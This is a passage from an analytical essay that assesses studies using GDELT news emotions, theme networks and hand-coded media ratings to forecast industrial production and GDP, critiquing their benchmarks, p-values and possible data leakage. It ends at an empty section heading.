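Tilly and colleagues used three benchmarks. The first uses only lagged output, the oil price and the Baltic dry index. The second adds emotion factors from about five million random GDELT articles, without the topic filter, and the third adds GDELT's average tone instead. They tested all of them with three-fold walk-forward validation, an out-of-sample test that adds months to the sample in blocks instead of one at a time. The table gives the RMSEs in percentage points and the percentage reductions calculated from them. The p-values are those Tilly and colleagues report from a small-sample version of the Diebold-Mariano test.

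| Country | RMSE with filtered emotions | RMSE of plain benchmark | Gain over plain benchmark | Gain over unfiltered news | p-value against plain benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 7.6308 | 7.7321 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.0338 |
| Japan | 2.2138 | 2.2429 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.0025 |
| South Korea | 2.4776 | 2.5079 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 0.0450 |
| Brazil | 4.0484 | 4.0942 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.0052 |
| UK | 2.4663 | 2.4870 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.1848 |
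| US | 1.6348 | 1.6439 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0000 |
| Turkey | 4.5785 | 4.5836 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1014 |
| Germany | 2.7957 | 2.7978 | 0.1% | −0.3% | 0.0103 |
| Mexico | 3.2630 | 3.2494 | −0.4% | −0.3% | 0.0767 |
| Norway | 2.2907 | 2.2647 | −1.1% | 2.1% | 0.0178 |

The average gain over the plain benchmark is about 0.5%. For the US, the emotion factors reduced the RMSE by 0.009 percentage point. The Federal Reserve's first estimate of monthly growth differs from its fourth by 0.24 percentage point on average, so a user of the forecast could not notice the improvement.

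Tilly and colleagues report that their model beat the benchmarks in eight countries. It beat the plain benchmark in eight but all three benchmarks in only seven, because its forecast for Germany was less accurate than the one from unfiltered news. Their count of significant differences also includes countries where their model did worse, such as Norway and Mexico. In six of the ten countries, their model had a smaller error than the plain benchmark and the difference had a p-value below 0.05.

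The larger gains over unfiltered news are weaker evidence for the filter than they seem, because unfiltered news was a poor baseline. Adding it to the plain benchmark made the forecasts worse in nine of the ten countries, all except Germany. GDELT's tone score did little better. It increased the error in seven countries, left it unchanged in Japan, and reduced it by less than 0.1% in Brazil and Mexico. These results suggest that adding GDELT's tone score directly to a forecast of industrial production is unlikely to help, at least in a model with a one-month lag.

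The Polish result also calls for caution. The benchmark for Poland missed by 7.7 points, almost five times the American error. Tilly and colleagues don't say whether they used seasonally adjusted data. If the Polish series was unadjusted, much of the error would come from holidays and other regular swings, which a benchmark with one lag can't predict. A news factor could then improve accuracy just by tracking those swings.

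For consumer prices, the emotion factors beat the plain benchmark in eight countries, about as many as for industrial production, but the size of the effect varied more. They improved the forecast by 4.6% in Germany but made it 1% worse in the US.

The researchers also ran in-sample Granger causality tests on every emotion score, correcting for the number of tests. They found 30 significant results for industrial production in Norway and five in the US, yet the emotion factors improved the US forecasts and worsened the Norwegian ones.

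To see which feelings mattered, Tilly and colleagues sorted the scores by hand into seven basic emotions and, for each emotion, added up the loadings, which measure how strongly each score relates to a factor. Happiness and anger ranked highest, both with a positive relationship to output. This finding is fragile because a sum of loadings tends to be larger for an emotion with more scores, and it isn't obvious why angrier news should come before higher output.

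The average gain for industrial production is half a percent. This doesn't support the description in the GDELT Project's *Using GDELT's Vast Emotional Archives To Forecast Economic Risk*, which cites the paper as part of a literature that "showcases just how powerful these measures can be".

### Networks of themes

Two of the three researchers then used GDELT's themes instead of its emotions to forecast industrial production in the US, Germany and Japan. In *Macroeconomic forecasting with statistically validated knowledge graphs*, Tilly and Livan (2021) used data from March 2015 to December 2020. They kept the same article filter but counted how often each pair of themes appeared in the same article. An article with the themes "inflation" and "strike", for example, added one to the link between them. Each month's articles for a country formed one network of about 4,000 themes and a million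 links.

Most of these links are accidental, so the researchers kept only those that were stronger than chance would explain. Their method, the disparity filter, compares each link's weight with what it would be if the theme's total weight were divided among its links at random. For a theme with k links, the probability that a given link gets at least a share p of the total weight is then (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. If a theme has 100 links, a link with 5% of the weight has a probability of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, and would normally be kept, while one with 1% of the weight has a probability of 37% and is removed. The filter removed about half of the themes and 90% of the links.

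Tilly and Livan then measured each theme's eigenvector centrality, which is high for themes that have links to other central themes. It is defined as cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼcⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the link between themes i and j and λ is a constant. A theme's centrality can therefore rise without the theme appearing in more articles, if it starts to appear alongside the main topics of the month. In early 2020, the centrality of themes such as "pneumonia" and "fever" rose first in Japan's network, then in Germany's and last in the United States', in line with the spread of COVID-19.

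These centralities gave thousands of predictors for 70 months. The researchers again applied partial least squares to the residuals from a model with lagged output, oil and the Baltic dry index. This time they used five factors, which explained around 70% of the variation in output.

| Country | RMSE with filtered theme networks | RMSE of plain benchmark | RMSE with unfiltered theme networks | Gain over plain benchmark | Gain over unfiltered networks |
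|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1.6139 | 1.6341 | 1.6144 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Germany | 2.6942 | 2.7079 | 2.7159 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Japan | 2.4978 | 2.5300 | 2.5049 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The forecasts also beat another benchmark that adds a single measure of how much the network's shape changed from the previous month. The gains over the plain benchmark are about as small as the gains from using emotions.

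In the US, unfiltered news provided 98% of the improvement over the plain benchmark, so selecting articles about economic growth added almost nothing. The pandemic is probably one reason. The strongest theme category in the most important American factor was "disease", which was widespread in 2020 news with or without a filter. An indicator that rises once in six years, in the same months as the largest fall in output, can look useful in this sample without helping to predict the next recession.

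The Granger tests gave many significant results in both directions. For the US, 673 were significant from themes to output and 583 from output to themes. For Japan, the counts were 552 and 556, respectively. Tilly and Livan find this unsurprising, since the press reports on the state of the economy as well as on events that affect it.

### Tiny gains with tiny p-values

Tilly and Livan report a p-value of 0.0000 for the American comparison between filtered and unfiltered networks, which had errors of 1.6139 and 1.6144. Taken at face value, the p-value implies that this difference of only 0.0005 percentage point is almost certainly real, which is hard to believe.

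The gap in mean squared error is 1.6144² − 1.6139², or about 0.0016. A p-value that rounds to 0.0000 requires a Diebold-Mariano statistic of about 4 or more, so the standard error of the gap can be at most 0.0004. With about 50 test months, the monthly difference in squared errors would need a standard deviation of no more than 0.003.

April 2020 makes this nearly impossible. US industrial production fell by more than 10% that month, and a model with one lag would have missed most of the fall. If the forecast was wrong by 10 points, changing it by 0.01 point changes the squared error by 0.2, about 70 times the allowed standard deviation. To keep the standard deviation that small, the two forecasts for that month would have to agree to within about a thousandth of a point, although they came from different sets of factors.

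The American result for emotions has a similar problem, with a gain of 0.6% and a p-value of 0.0000. In the hypothetical example earlier, a gain of 5% needed 246 months to become significant. The test also tends to find significance too rarely when one model contains the other, as here, so such low p-values are even more surprising. South Korea shows the opposite pattern, with the largest gain over unfiltered emotions in that comparison (3.1%) but a p-value of 0.9890.

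Neither paper specifies which errors went into the test. The RMSE may be an average over the folds while the test pools all the months, for instance, which could make their results diverge. But some p-values are also identical where they should differ. Both papers report 0.0103 against the plain benchmark and 0.0093 against the second benchmark for Germany, although the sample, the news factors and the definition of the second benchmark differ between them. In the emotions paper, the p-values against unfiltered news, 0.0017 for Turkey and 0.0812 for Japan, are the same for industrial production and consumer prices. The simplest explanation is errors in copying the tables. Until someone recomputes the p-values, they deserve little weight, and the RMSE figures are the better guide.

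### What a forecaster could have known

The benchmark in both GDELT papers leaves out business surveys. This is the most important omission for practical use, since some of the improvement attributed to the news factors may come from information that a purchasing managers' index already contains. *Manufacturing Sentiment*, a Federal Reserve study of the written comments in a manufacturing survey, makes a more demanding comparison. It tests the comments against the numerical answers from the same survey and finds that the text still improves out-of-sample forecasts of industrial production.

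The sample is short and ends in an extraordinary year. If "three folds" means three test blocks, as it does in widely used software, the 64 months of the emotions study split into four blocks of 16. Its first model then had seven coefficients estimated from about 16 months of data, and the theme study's first model had nine estimated from about 17 months.

The last test block contains the pandemic, and both papers report much larger errors there. The American RMSE of 1.6348 over 48 test months corresponds to a total squared error of about 128. If the forecast for April 2020 was wrong by 10 points, that month alone would account for 100 of the total, and most of the American result would depend on it. Tilly and colleagues say their model also beat the benchmarks for most countries in the pandemic block, and Tilly and Livan say the same of theirs. But neither paper gives errors for each block,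 so readers can't see whether news helped in ordinary months.

Within each fold of a proper walk-forward test, the researcher repeats every step that uses data, including rescaling the scores, fitting the first regression, choosing the number of factors and calculating the partial least squares weights. Neither paper reports doing this, and both describe extracting the factors before splitting the data, which could invalidate the test.

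If they calculated the weights once, on the full sample, future data leaked into the forecasts. The weights come from covariances with output, so a news factor for 2017 would depend on industrial production in 2020. April 2020 would dominate the weights, because a month with a residual of −10 counts twenty times as much as one with a residual of 0.5 and the same emotion score. The forecasts for the last block would also use weights fitted to the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

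The small gains don't settle whether leakage occurred. Leakage usually makes results look too good, and a 0.6% gain is hardly suspicious, but even severe leakage might produce only a small gain if the researchers fitted the factors to output in the same month rather than the following one. A factor fitted that way could match August's output closely and still be a poor predictor of September's, which is what the model uses it for. The papers don't report which month was used. The researchers could answer the question by publishing their code or stating what they refitted in each fold.

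The article filter raises a milder version of the same problem. The 1,000 labelled articles are a random sample, so the network that selected articles from 2016 may have been trained on articles from 2020. This probably had little effect, because the labels record relevance, not output.

Neither paper mentions data vintages or release dates. Without vintages, the tests are at best pseudo-real-time. Data revisions affect the benchmark too, so they need not favour the news model, but they are large compared with its gains. When two forecasts differ by less than 1%, using a different vintage of the target could change which is more accurate.

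The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. In both papers they call the work a proof of concept that doesn't try to optimise performance, and they note that they studied only linear relationships. Tilly and colleagues add that they used few other macroeconomic indicators as controls, and Tilly and Livan say they tried only a few ways of measuring a network. Both teams say GDELT's short history is a problem for monthly data. Tilly and colleagues hoped to repeat the experiment once GDELT had extended its records back to 1979. That extension hasn't arrived, but a repeat with data through November 2026 would have more than twice as many months, and most of the added months would come after the lockdowns.

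### Later work with GDELT

No published study seems to have done that replication, and researchers who have used GDELT since then have mostly forecast other variables. In *Neural Forecasting of the Italian Sovereign Bond Market with Economic News* (2022), Consoli, Tiozzo Pezzoli and Tosetti studied Italian government bonds. Like Tilly and colleagues, they selected GKG articles by theme, but they kept those about macroeconomic vulnerability and debt. They remarked that only a few financial and macroeconomic studies had used the GKG. Bond prices are not revised, and because they are available every day, they provide far more observations to match with daily news than monthly output figures do. Success in forecasting bonds would therefore be little evidence that GDELT can predict industrial production.

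GDELT's event data performed poorly in a study of annual growth, though the study did not test forecasting. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) estimates how GDP responds to a change in political alignment between countries. A rise of one standard deviation in the paper's own index was associated with GDP about 2.8% higher after three years. When the researchers built the index from GDELT events for the same period, 1979–2019, the response was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same was true when they used ICEWS events, over a shorter period. All the indexes had the same scale, so a difference in units can't explain the result. Random errors in coding events may be part of the reason.

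The closest later work on monthly activity concerns unemployment. *Tracking socio-economic activities in European countries with unconventional data* (2022) describes an early experiment in nowcasting it for Germany, Spain, France and Italy. European Commission researchers combined GDELT with Google searches and a commercial archive of Dow Jones news, and concluded that these sources added value. A gain from the combination doesn't show that GDELT contributed to it. The search data could well account for the gain, since people who lose their jobs often look for benefits and vacancies online before they appear in any official count. Isolating GDELT's contribution would require comparing forecasts with and without it, with all the other sources included in both.

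## GDELT in the European Commission's pandemic nowcasts

In spring 2020, during the first lockdowns, a team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began a much larger project that also used GDELT, nowcasting quarterly GDP for France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The team soon found that its existing models were mostly missing the collapse in GDP. In July the Commission expected euro-area GDP to fall by about 13.5% in the second quarter, according to Agence Europe's *Economic impact of Covid-19 pandemic in EU will be greater than expected* (2020).

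*Testing big data in a big crisis* (Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team responded by searching for indicators that were available immediately and adding new kinds of model. The study nowcasts GDP, which covers much more than industry, so it is only indirect evidence on whether news predicts industrial production. But in this case a public institution used GDELT in nowcasts before anyone knew the outcome.

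### GDELT among 1,134 series

Every Friday at 2 p.m. the team collected the latest value of each series and converted daily and weekly data to monthly averages. The dataset grew to 1,134 series for the four countries and the euro area. Some were traditional series, meaning official statistics, business surveys and financial prices. The rest were alternative data (mostly by-products of other activities), such as electricity use, air pollution, Airbnb reviews, flights, Google searches and news coverage.

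Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Big Data in a Big Crisis*, the working-paper version, explain how they built the GDELT series. They took articles from newspapers in each country and kept those with at least two keywords on one of five topics: macroeconomic policy, economic growth, labour and social protection, debt, and disease. For each topic they measured three things:

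- **Attention** is the topic's share of all stories published in the country.
- **Tone** consists of GDELT's own score and three counts from Loughran and McDonald's financial dictionary, for positive, negative and uncertain words.
- **Emotion** consists of word counts for anxiety, anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus a separate happiness score.

If every measure exists for every topic, there are 70 series per country and 280 in all. The approach came from a study of government bonds by one of the same researchers and two co-authors. In *Emotions in Macroeconomic News and their Impact on the European Bond Market*, Consoli, Tiozzo Pezzoli and Tosetti (2021) found that negative emotions in the news improved forecasts of the gap between Italian and German bond yields in turbulent periods, but they found no such improvement for Spain.

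The GDELT series start in March 2015, so they covered only 20 complete quarters before the second quarter of 2020. Google search data went back to 2004, but mobile-phone data on people's movements began only in 2020.

### How the team averaged its models

The team used five kinds of model, and GDELT could enter only some of them.

| Kind of model | Data it used | Room for GDELT |
|---|---|---|
| Single-indicator equations | Past GDP and one other series | Yes |
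| MIDAS regressions | Monthly series without missing values | Only where the late start didn't rule it out |
| Dynamic factor model | About 20 series, mainly surveys and newspaper sentiment | No |
| Bayesian vector autoregression, a system of equations for several variables at once | GDP, unemployment, prices, surveys and one newspaper sentiment index | No |
| Machine learning, usually a neural network | The full dataset | Yes |

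The neural networks filled gaps in a series with its average. The data went back to 1995, but a GDELT series had no values for about 20 of the 25 years before the pandemic, so it was constant over that period.

Bayesian model averaging combines the nowcasts from all these models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Each model produces a range of possible GDP growth rates and a probability density for each of them. Once the official figure is out, the density that the model had given to that figure is its predictive likelihood for the quarter, which is high if the model considered the outcome likely and low if it was confidently wrong. The weight of model i in quarter t is proportional to its prior weight times all its past predictive likelihoods:

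wᵢ ∝ Pr(Mᵢ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ₋₁

The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose that model A uses only past GDP, model B uses news, and both start with the same prior weight. Over three calm quarters, A has likelihoods of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and B has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.294 and 0.210, so A gets 58% of the weight and B 42%. In the fourth quarter, a lockdown causes a fall in GDP that has a likelihood of 0.001 under A and 0.02 under B. The products become 0.00029 and 0.0042, and B now has 93% of the weight.

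One extreme quarter can therefore outweigh years of ordinary performance. This lets the average adapt quickly, but a model can also dominate it because its error was smaller in a single quarter.

The same weights can be used to measure each variable's importance by its inclusion probability, which is the total weight of all the models that contain it. If a model with electricity and labour news has a weight of 0.5, a model with electricity alone has 0.3 and a model with factory orders has 0.2, then electricity has an inclusion probability of 0.8, labour news 0.5 and factory orders 0.2.

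A variable can have a high inclusion probability without improving the nowcast. In this example, labour news gets 0.5 even if all of the first model's accuracy came from electricity. A neural network that uses the full dataset adds the same amount to every variable's total, so the ranking of variables probably depends mostly on the smaller models.

### A survey to set the weights during lockdown

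In April 2020, past performance was a poor basis for weighting the models, because it favoured those that had done well in calm years. The official GDP figure that would have corrected the weights was months away. The team also had hundreds of untested alternative data series and expected most of them to add only noise.

It therefore asked 40 economists how much activity each sector had lost where they lived, with five possible answers from "unaffected" to complete shutdown. The survey closed on 30 April, before respondents could see economic data for that month. Half expected restaurants and hotels to shut down completely, and more than half expected losses of at least 75% in retail, construction and real estate. They expected public administration, health and finance to be unaffected.

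The team averaged the answers, weighting them by each sector's share of GDP, then multiplied the result by the fraction of the quarter spent in lockdown. For example, if sectors producing half of GDP lose 60% of their activity and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 30%. If the lockdown lasts 45 of the quarter's 90 days, the expected effect is a 15% fall.

The team used this number to set prior weights for the models rather than as a direct input to the nowcast. The closer a model's forecast was to the expected fall, the more prior weight it got, following a normal curve whose width reflected the disagreement among respondents. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a model forecasting a 10% fall would get about 55 times the prior weight of one forecasting no change. A good enough record could still outweigh a low prior weight.

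In the third quarter the problem was reversed, with some machine-learning models extrapolating the slump and predicting a further decline. Models using flight and tourism data also predicted a further decline, while those using industrial data pointed to a quick recovery. The team set the days of lockdown to zero, which lowered the weight of models whose predictions were far from a full recovery, and returned to equal prior weights from the fourth quarter.

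Barbaglia and colleagues report that the average that included the survey was significantly more accurate than one without it, but they did not publish the detailed results. The survey also favoured choosing any variable that moved sharply in spring 2020, whether or not it had a stable relationship with output.

### Which variables the models favoured

After each GDP release, the team recalculated the inclusion probabilities and identified the best variables for that quarter. In the second quarter of 2020, alternative data made up about 80% of the best variables in Germany and Italy and 60% in France and Spain. GDELT accounted for about 75% of the best alternative variables in Italy. In Germany, electricity data accounted for about 25%, and the best alternative variables also included air quality and Airbnb data.

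The highest-ranked GDELT measures tracked attention to labour and macroeconomic issues. The highest-ranked Google searches were also about jobs, such as "curriculum vitae". In the American result from Tilly and Livan's theme networks, "disease" was the strongest category. The European result is more encouraging because coverage of jobs has a plausible connection to output in any recession.

None of the best variables came from mobile-phone data or the official counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, which had too little history. Prompt publication mattered more than daily updates, and some of the best alternative series were weekly or monthly.

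Alternative data fell to 10–15% of the best variables in every country from the third quarter of 2020, although they regained some importance in early 2021. Barbaglia and colleagues caution that part of the decline is artificial, because they added about 60 traditional series in the last quarter of 2020. The decline already appears in the third-quarter results, but the team could calculate those results only after third-quarter GDP was released in the fourth quarter, so the timing doesn't show how much the new series contributed.

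GDELT's success in Italy has a similar problem, because the result depends on how many series each source supplied. The single-indicator equations used several versions of each variable, including levels and growth rates, with lags of up to three months. Three versions and three lags would turn 70 GDELT series into 630 equations. Some of these would probably predict a large fall in a particular quarter by chance, and the averaging would then give them a high weight. The survey can't be why GDELT did better in Italy than elsewhere, since the team used the same expected effect for all four countries.

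In a later conference poster, Barbaglia, Cales and colleagues looked back at which data had mattered, and their list was much less favourable to GDELT. It contained 80 macroeconomic, financial and labour market indicators, nine business surveys, ten Google search terms and only one GDELT indicator, on economic growth.

### Accuracy by month of the quarter

Barbaglia and colleagues tested the averaged nowcast on the 33 quarters from the end of 2011 to the end of 2019, then extended the test through the pandemic. They made a nowcast at the end of each month of the quarter. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. The table gives this error relative to that of a random walk, which repeats the last known value. The table also includes a first-order autoregression, which predicts each quarter's value from the previous quarter's.

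| Period | Forecast | France | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | Autoregression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Average, first month | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| | Average, second month | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| | Average, third month | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Including the pandemic | Autoregression | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| | Average, first month | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
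| | Average, second month | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| | Average, third month | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Before the pandemic, the nowcast's first-month error was 29% larger than the random walk's in Italy and 67% larger in Spain, according to the researchers' own figures, although they write that it beat the random walk in all countries. In Germany the first-month nowcast was slightly worse than the autoregression, and in France it was only slightly better.

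In normal times, a system with access to all these alternative data had little or no advantage over a simple regression at the end of a quarter's first month. News data should be most useful then. At the end of January, for example, forecasters have a full month of newspapers but no official output figures for the quarter.

The later nowcasts look much more accurate, perhaps implausibly so. If the random walk missed German growth by a plausible 0.5 percentage point on average, a relative error of 0.14 means an average miss of only 0.07 point, even though a forecaster at the end of March has German industrial production only for January.

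One possible explanation is leakage. The paper's text describes weights based on past performance, but the product in its formula for the weights includes the likelihood for the quarter being nowcast. This may be a notation error. But if the code did the same, it gave more weight to models that predicted that quarter well, using an outcome that was not yet known at the time of the nowcast.

The nowcasts also score less well on the full range of outcomes, as measured by the pinball loss, which rises when a forecast distribution is in the wrong place or too wide. For Germany in the third month, the relative loss before the pandemic was 0.67, compared with 0.14 for the central nowcast, so the range was probably much too wide. For Spain, the loss was 68% to 88% larger than the random walk's in all three months.

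Including the pandemic improves most of the results, but a few extreme quarters then dominate the average. SUERF's *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements* describes the same problem. The first-month nowcasts for France, Italy and Spain cut the error by more than half but were not significantly better than the random walk.

The random walk is also an especially weak benchmark in such a period. A forecast of zero growth can beat it without using any data, as with industrial production in autumn 2026. If GDP falls 12% after a flat quarter, rises 12% and then stays level, the zero forecast has a relative error of 0.50, close to some of the first-month results in the table.

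The Commission's own country economists would be a more demanding benchmark. Barbaglia and colleagues concluded on their poster that alternative data help in troubled times but "still cannot beat the country desk". The published study doesn't make this comparison or test the average against a standard survey-based nowcast.

The test was also only pseudo-real-time, because it used GDP figures as revised up to July 2022. The team made real nowcasts from spring 2020 onward, before the official figures existed. Publishing those separately, with the first GDP release for each quarter, would have provided stronger evidence than the table.

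### With and without alternative data

To measure the value of alternative data, the team compared its full average with one that used only traditional series. This benchmark is a better test than the random walk because it includes surveys and official statistics.

By the end of 2019, the full version had accumulated a gain of about 10 to 15 percentage points in every country. The researchers label the measure a relative difference in total absolute error, so the total error was probably 10% to 15% smaller. If the gain were in points of GDP growth, it would be 0.3 to 0.45 point per quarter, which is implausibly large for calm years.

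The gains from alternative data increased sharply when the pandemic began, but later results differed by country. In France and Spain, the data kept improving the nowcasts throughout 2020. In Germany, and to a lesser extent in Italy, they helped in the first half of the year, made the nowcasts worse in the second, and helped again in 2021. Italy is where GDELT had been most prominent among the best alternative variables, so an indicator's success in one quarter of a crisis may not last until the next.

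As in the Commission's unemployment experiment, the team removed all the alternative data at once, so these gains don't show what GDELT itself contributed. GDELT cannot have contributed anything in the 13 test quarters before 2015, because its series did not exist yet. A model would then have needed several more quarters of GDELT data to estimate a relationship. After that, any gain could have come from electricity, Google searches or the Centre's separate newspaper sentiment indicators.

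*Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025), a later study that included one of the same researchers, isolated the contribution of news, using articles from the Factiva archive instead of GDELT. It used real-time data vintages and found that news improved nowcasts of euro-area GDP by only 1% to 5%.

The Centre has published most of the data needed for a test that removes only GDELT, including past vintages, in the collection *Euro Area Macro-economic nowcasting* (2022). The collection is described as updated weekly, but according to its catalogue entry, the *Italy nowcasting* (2026) dataset is completed and ends in September 2022. That coverage is long enough to repeat the original test but leaves out most of the period since the pandemic.

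## Media reports and German industrial production

GDELT's emotions and themes cut the forecast error for German industrial production by at most half a percent, in tests that left out business surveys. Ulbricht, Kholodilin and Thomas (2016) ran a much harder test in *Do Media Data Help to Predict German Industrial Production?* They used the data vintages available on each forecast date and compared news with dozens of other indicators. These included the ifo Institute's monthly survey of German firms, which covers current business and expectations for the next six months. Human readers, rather than software, produced their news data.

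### Rating the news by hand

Media Tenor International, a Swiss company, employs coders who record each report's topic and country, whether it concerns the past, present or future, and whether its tone is positive, negative or neutral. Before they start, coders must score at least 0.85 for agreement with a trainer's version, and they lose the job if they fall below 0.80 in later checks. For the period from 2001 to early 2014, they rated 80,675 reports on the state of the economy. These came from five television newscasts, the magazines *Spiegel* and *Focus*, and the tabloid *Bild*, but no business newspaper. One of the three researchers, Thomas, was head of research at Media Tenor, which supplied the data.

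The basic index is the balance of positive and negative reports:

B = 100 × (positive − negative) / (positive + negative + neutral)

If 20 of 100 reports are positive, 34 negative and 46 neutral, the index is −14. That is about the average for reports on Germany's economic future. A second kind of index, the media climate, copies the formula of ifo's business climate and combines the balances for the present and the future:

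climate = √((B_present + 100) × (B_future + 100))

With typical German values of −25 and −14, the climate is √(75 × 86), or about 80, where 100 would be neutral.

Ulbricht and his co-authors built 17 indices, varying the time, region and topic of the reports. The index for Germany's future, which turned out to matter most, uses just over 100 reports a month. With shares like those in the example, random variation in which reports appear gives this index a standard error of about 7 points. The index has a standard deviation of 19, so most of its movement isn't sampling noise, although the true standard error is higher because several newscasts often cover the same event.

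### Twelve horizons and 171 models

The target is annualised growth over the next h months, with h running from 1 to 12:

growth = (1200/h) × ln(IPₜ₊ₕ / IPₜ)

The 12-month forecast therefore concerns total growth over the coming year, not growth in the twelfth month.

The benchmark is an autoregression of industrial production growth, and each competing model adds one indicator to it. At each forecast date, the latest growth figure is two months old, while media, survey and financial data are current. The researchers re-estimated every model each month on the latest 60 months of data, with up to 12 lags of each variable. The first forecast uses data available in December 2005, and the last 12-month forecast uses data available in November 2013.

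The competing indicators included interest rates, share prices, orders, hours worked, and surveys of firms, consumers and financial analysts. Many entered both as levels and as changes, which gave 171 models in total, 34 of them with media data. They did not include turnover, one of the hard indicators that a selection algorithm picked for German industrial production in Lehmann and Wohlrabe's *Looking into the Black Box of Boosting* (2015).

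Ulbricht and colleagues ranked the models by RMSE and used the Clark-West test to compare each one with the benchmark. Because one of 171 models can rank first by chance, they also calculated a model confidence set. This procedure tests whether all the models are equally accurate, drops the worst one if they aren't, and repeats until it finds no significant difference in accuracy among those left.

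The table shows the best media index at each horizon. The RMSE is in percentage points of annualised growth.

| Months ahead | Best media index | RMSE | Relative RMSE | Rank of 171 | Most accurate indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germany, present | 28.37 | 0.91 | 93 | Firms' production expectations (European Commission survey) |
| 2 | Germany, present | 32.73 | 0.89 | 94 | ifo climate, capital goods |
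| 3 | All countries, present | 33.78 | 0.87 | 90 | OECD leading indicator |
| 4 | All countries, present | 31.08 | 0.84 | 71 | ifo climate, capital goods |
| 5 | Germany, present | 23.27 | 0.74 | 44 | OECD leading indicator |
| 6 | Germany, present | 17.50 | 0.66 | 33 | ifo climate, capital goods |
| 7 | All countries, present | 13.33 | 0.68 | 27 | OECD leading indicator |
| 8 | All countries, present | 10.53 | 0.83 | 13 | Change in ifo climate |
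| 9 | Germany, future | 9.17 | 0.85 | 5 | Change in ifo climate |
| 10 | Germany, future | 8.43 | 0.83 | 1 | Germany, future |
| 11 | Germany, climate | 8.69 | 0.77 | 1 | Germany, climate |
| 12 | Germany, future | 8.46 | 0.77 | 1 | Germany, future |

At horizons of 10 to 12 months, a media index was the most accurate indicator and beat the benchmark by 17% to 23%, which was significant at the 1% level. At one to three months, the best media index beat the benchmark by 9% to 13%, but the difference was not significant, about 90 other models were more accurate, and the model confidence set excluded the media indices. For a forecaster who already has the surveys, this is strong evidence against using media tone on its own to predict the next few months.

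The researchers credit surveys with the best forecasts up to nine months ahead, but in their table the OECD's composite leading indicator came first at three, five and seven months. Only the Bundesbank's series seem to have been used as they stood at the time of each forecast, so the OECD indicator may have benefited from later revisions. For German GDP, however, *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models for GDP* found that using final instead of real-time data had little effect on the relative performance of indicator models. Final data risked understating the value of surveys only when forecasters combined them with hard data.

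### A benchmark that zero growth could beat

A 9% gain at one month would be large compared with the GDELT results, but it ranked only 93rd. The benchmark must have been poor if most indicators improved on it by more than 9%. It probably overfit the data, because it could include up to 12 lags estimated from only 60 months of observations.

The errors during the financial crisis confirm the problem. In the 19 months from December 2008 to June 2010, the benchmark's RMSE at three months was about 91 percentage points of annualised growth, or 23% over three months. That is roughly as large as the whole fall in German output during the crisis. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

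The benchmark was also weak at 12 months, with an RMSE of 11.0 points (8.46/0.77). *News-based forecasts of macroeconomic indicators* (Feuerriegel and Gordon, 2018) gives annual averages of German industrial production, which allow a rough comparison. A forecast of zero growth every year from 2007 to 2014 would have had an RMSE of about 8.6 points. Growth measured month by month varies more than annual averages, so the zero forecast would probably have done somewhat worse in the actual test. Even so, the media index's advantage over the zero forecast was probably much smaller than the reported 23%.

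The media index's first place among 171 models is still informative, because the surveys were added to the same poor benchmark. But the 96 forecasts at 12 months overlap heavily and cover only about eight separate years, and the 19 crisis months account for more than half of the index's total squared error at that horizon. The targets at 10, 11 and 12 months are almost the same, so ranking first at all three is closer to one success than to three.

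Within the crisis months, the media indices ranked second or third at these horizons. Consumers' opinion of how prices had changed over the past year ranked first. German inflation averaged 2.6% in 2008, before output collapsed, and 0.3% in 2009, before it recovered, so past inflation happened to predict the direction of output correctly. Few economists would rely on that relationship in the next recession, and the media indices' high rank in the same months deserves similar caution.

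The researchers also checked how often each model had a forecast breakdown, meaning that its errors became significantly larger than its past fit suggested. In the crisis months, forecasts from the index for Germany's future broke down 58% to 74% of the time at horizons of 10 to 12 months, compared with 51% to 56% for the average model. Forecasts from the ZEW survey of financial analysts almost never broke down at 11 and 12 months, but they were less accurate over the whole test than those from the media indices, with a relative RMSE of 0.89 to 0.90.

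### Does monetary policy explain the lag?

Ulbricht and colleagues call the 10- to 12-month result "hardly surprising", because interest rate changes take about a year to have their full effect on output. By their explanation, the media report a central bank's announcement long before factories respond to it.

Their data give this explanation little support. Only 382 of the 17,916 reports on Germany's future, or 2%, concern monetary policy, which was too few to build a German monetary index. Taxation, the labour market and the government budget each account for at least seven times as many. The comparison did include an index of monetary news from all countries, but it was not the best media index at any horizon. It also included interest rates and the gaps between short and long rates, which measure monetary policy more directly than the tone of the evening news, but none of these outperformed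 the leading media indices at 10 to 12 months.

The 12-month results are also hard to interpret because the target is total growth over the next 12 months, including the early months, when a policy change has had little effect. A good result therefore doesn't show that news predicts growth in the twelfth month.

The researchers also offer a broader explanation: news changes expectations, which change orders, and firms then need time to adjust production and staff. This fits the success of the future-oriented index better, but it does not explain why ifo's question about business expectations, which should capture the same change in mood, was less accurate that far ahead. Because the benchmark was poor and there was only one large recession, there is a serious possibility that the index's success was due to chance.

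### What news could add to ifo

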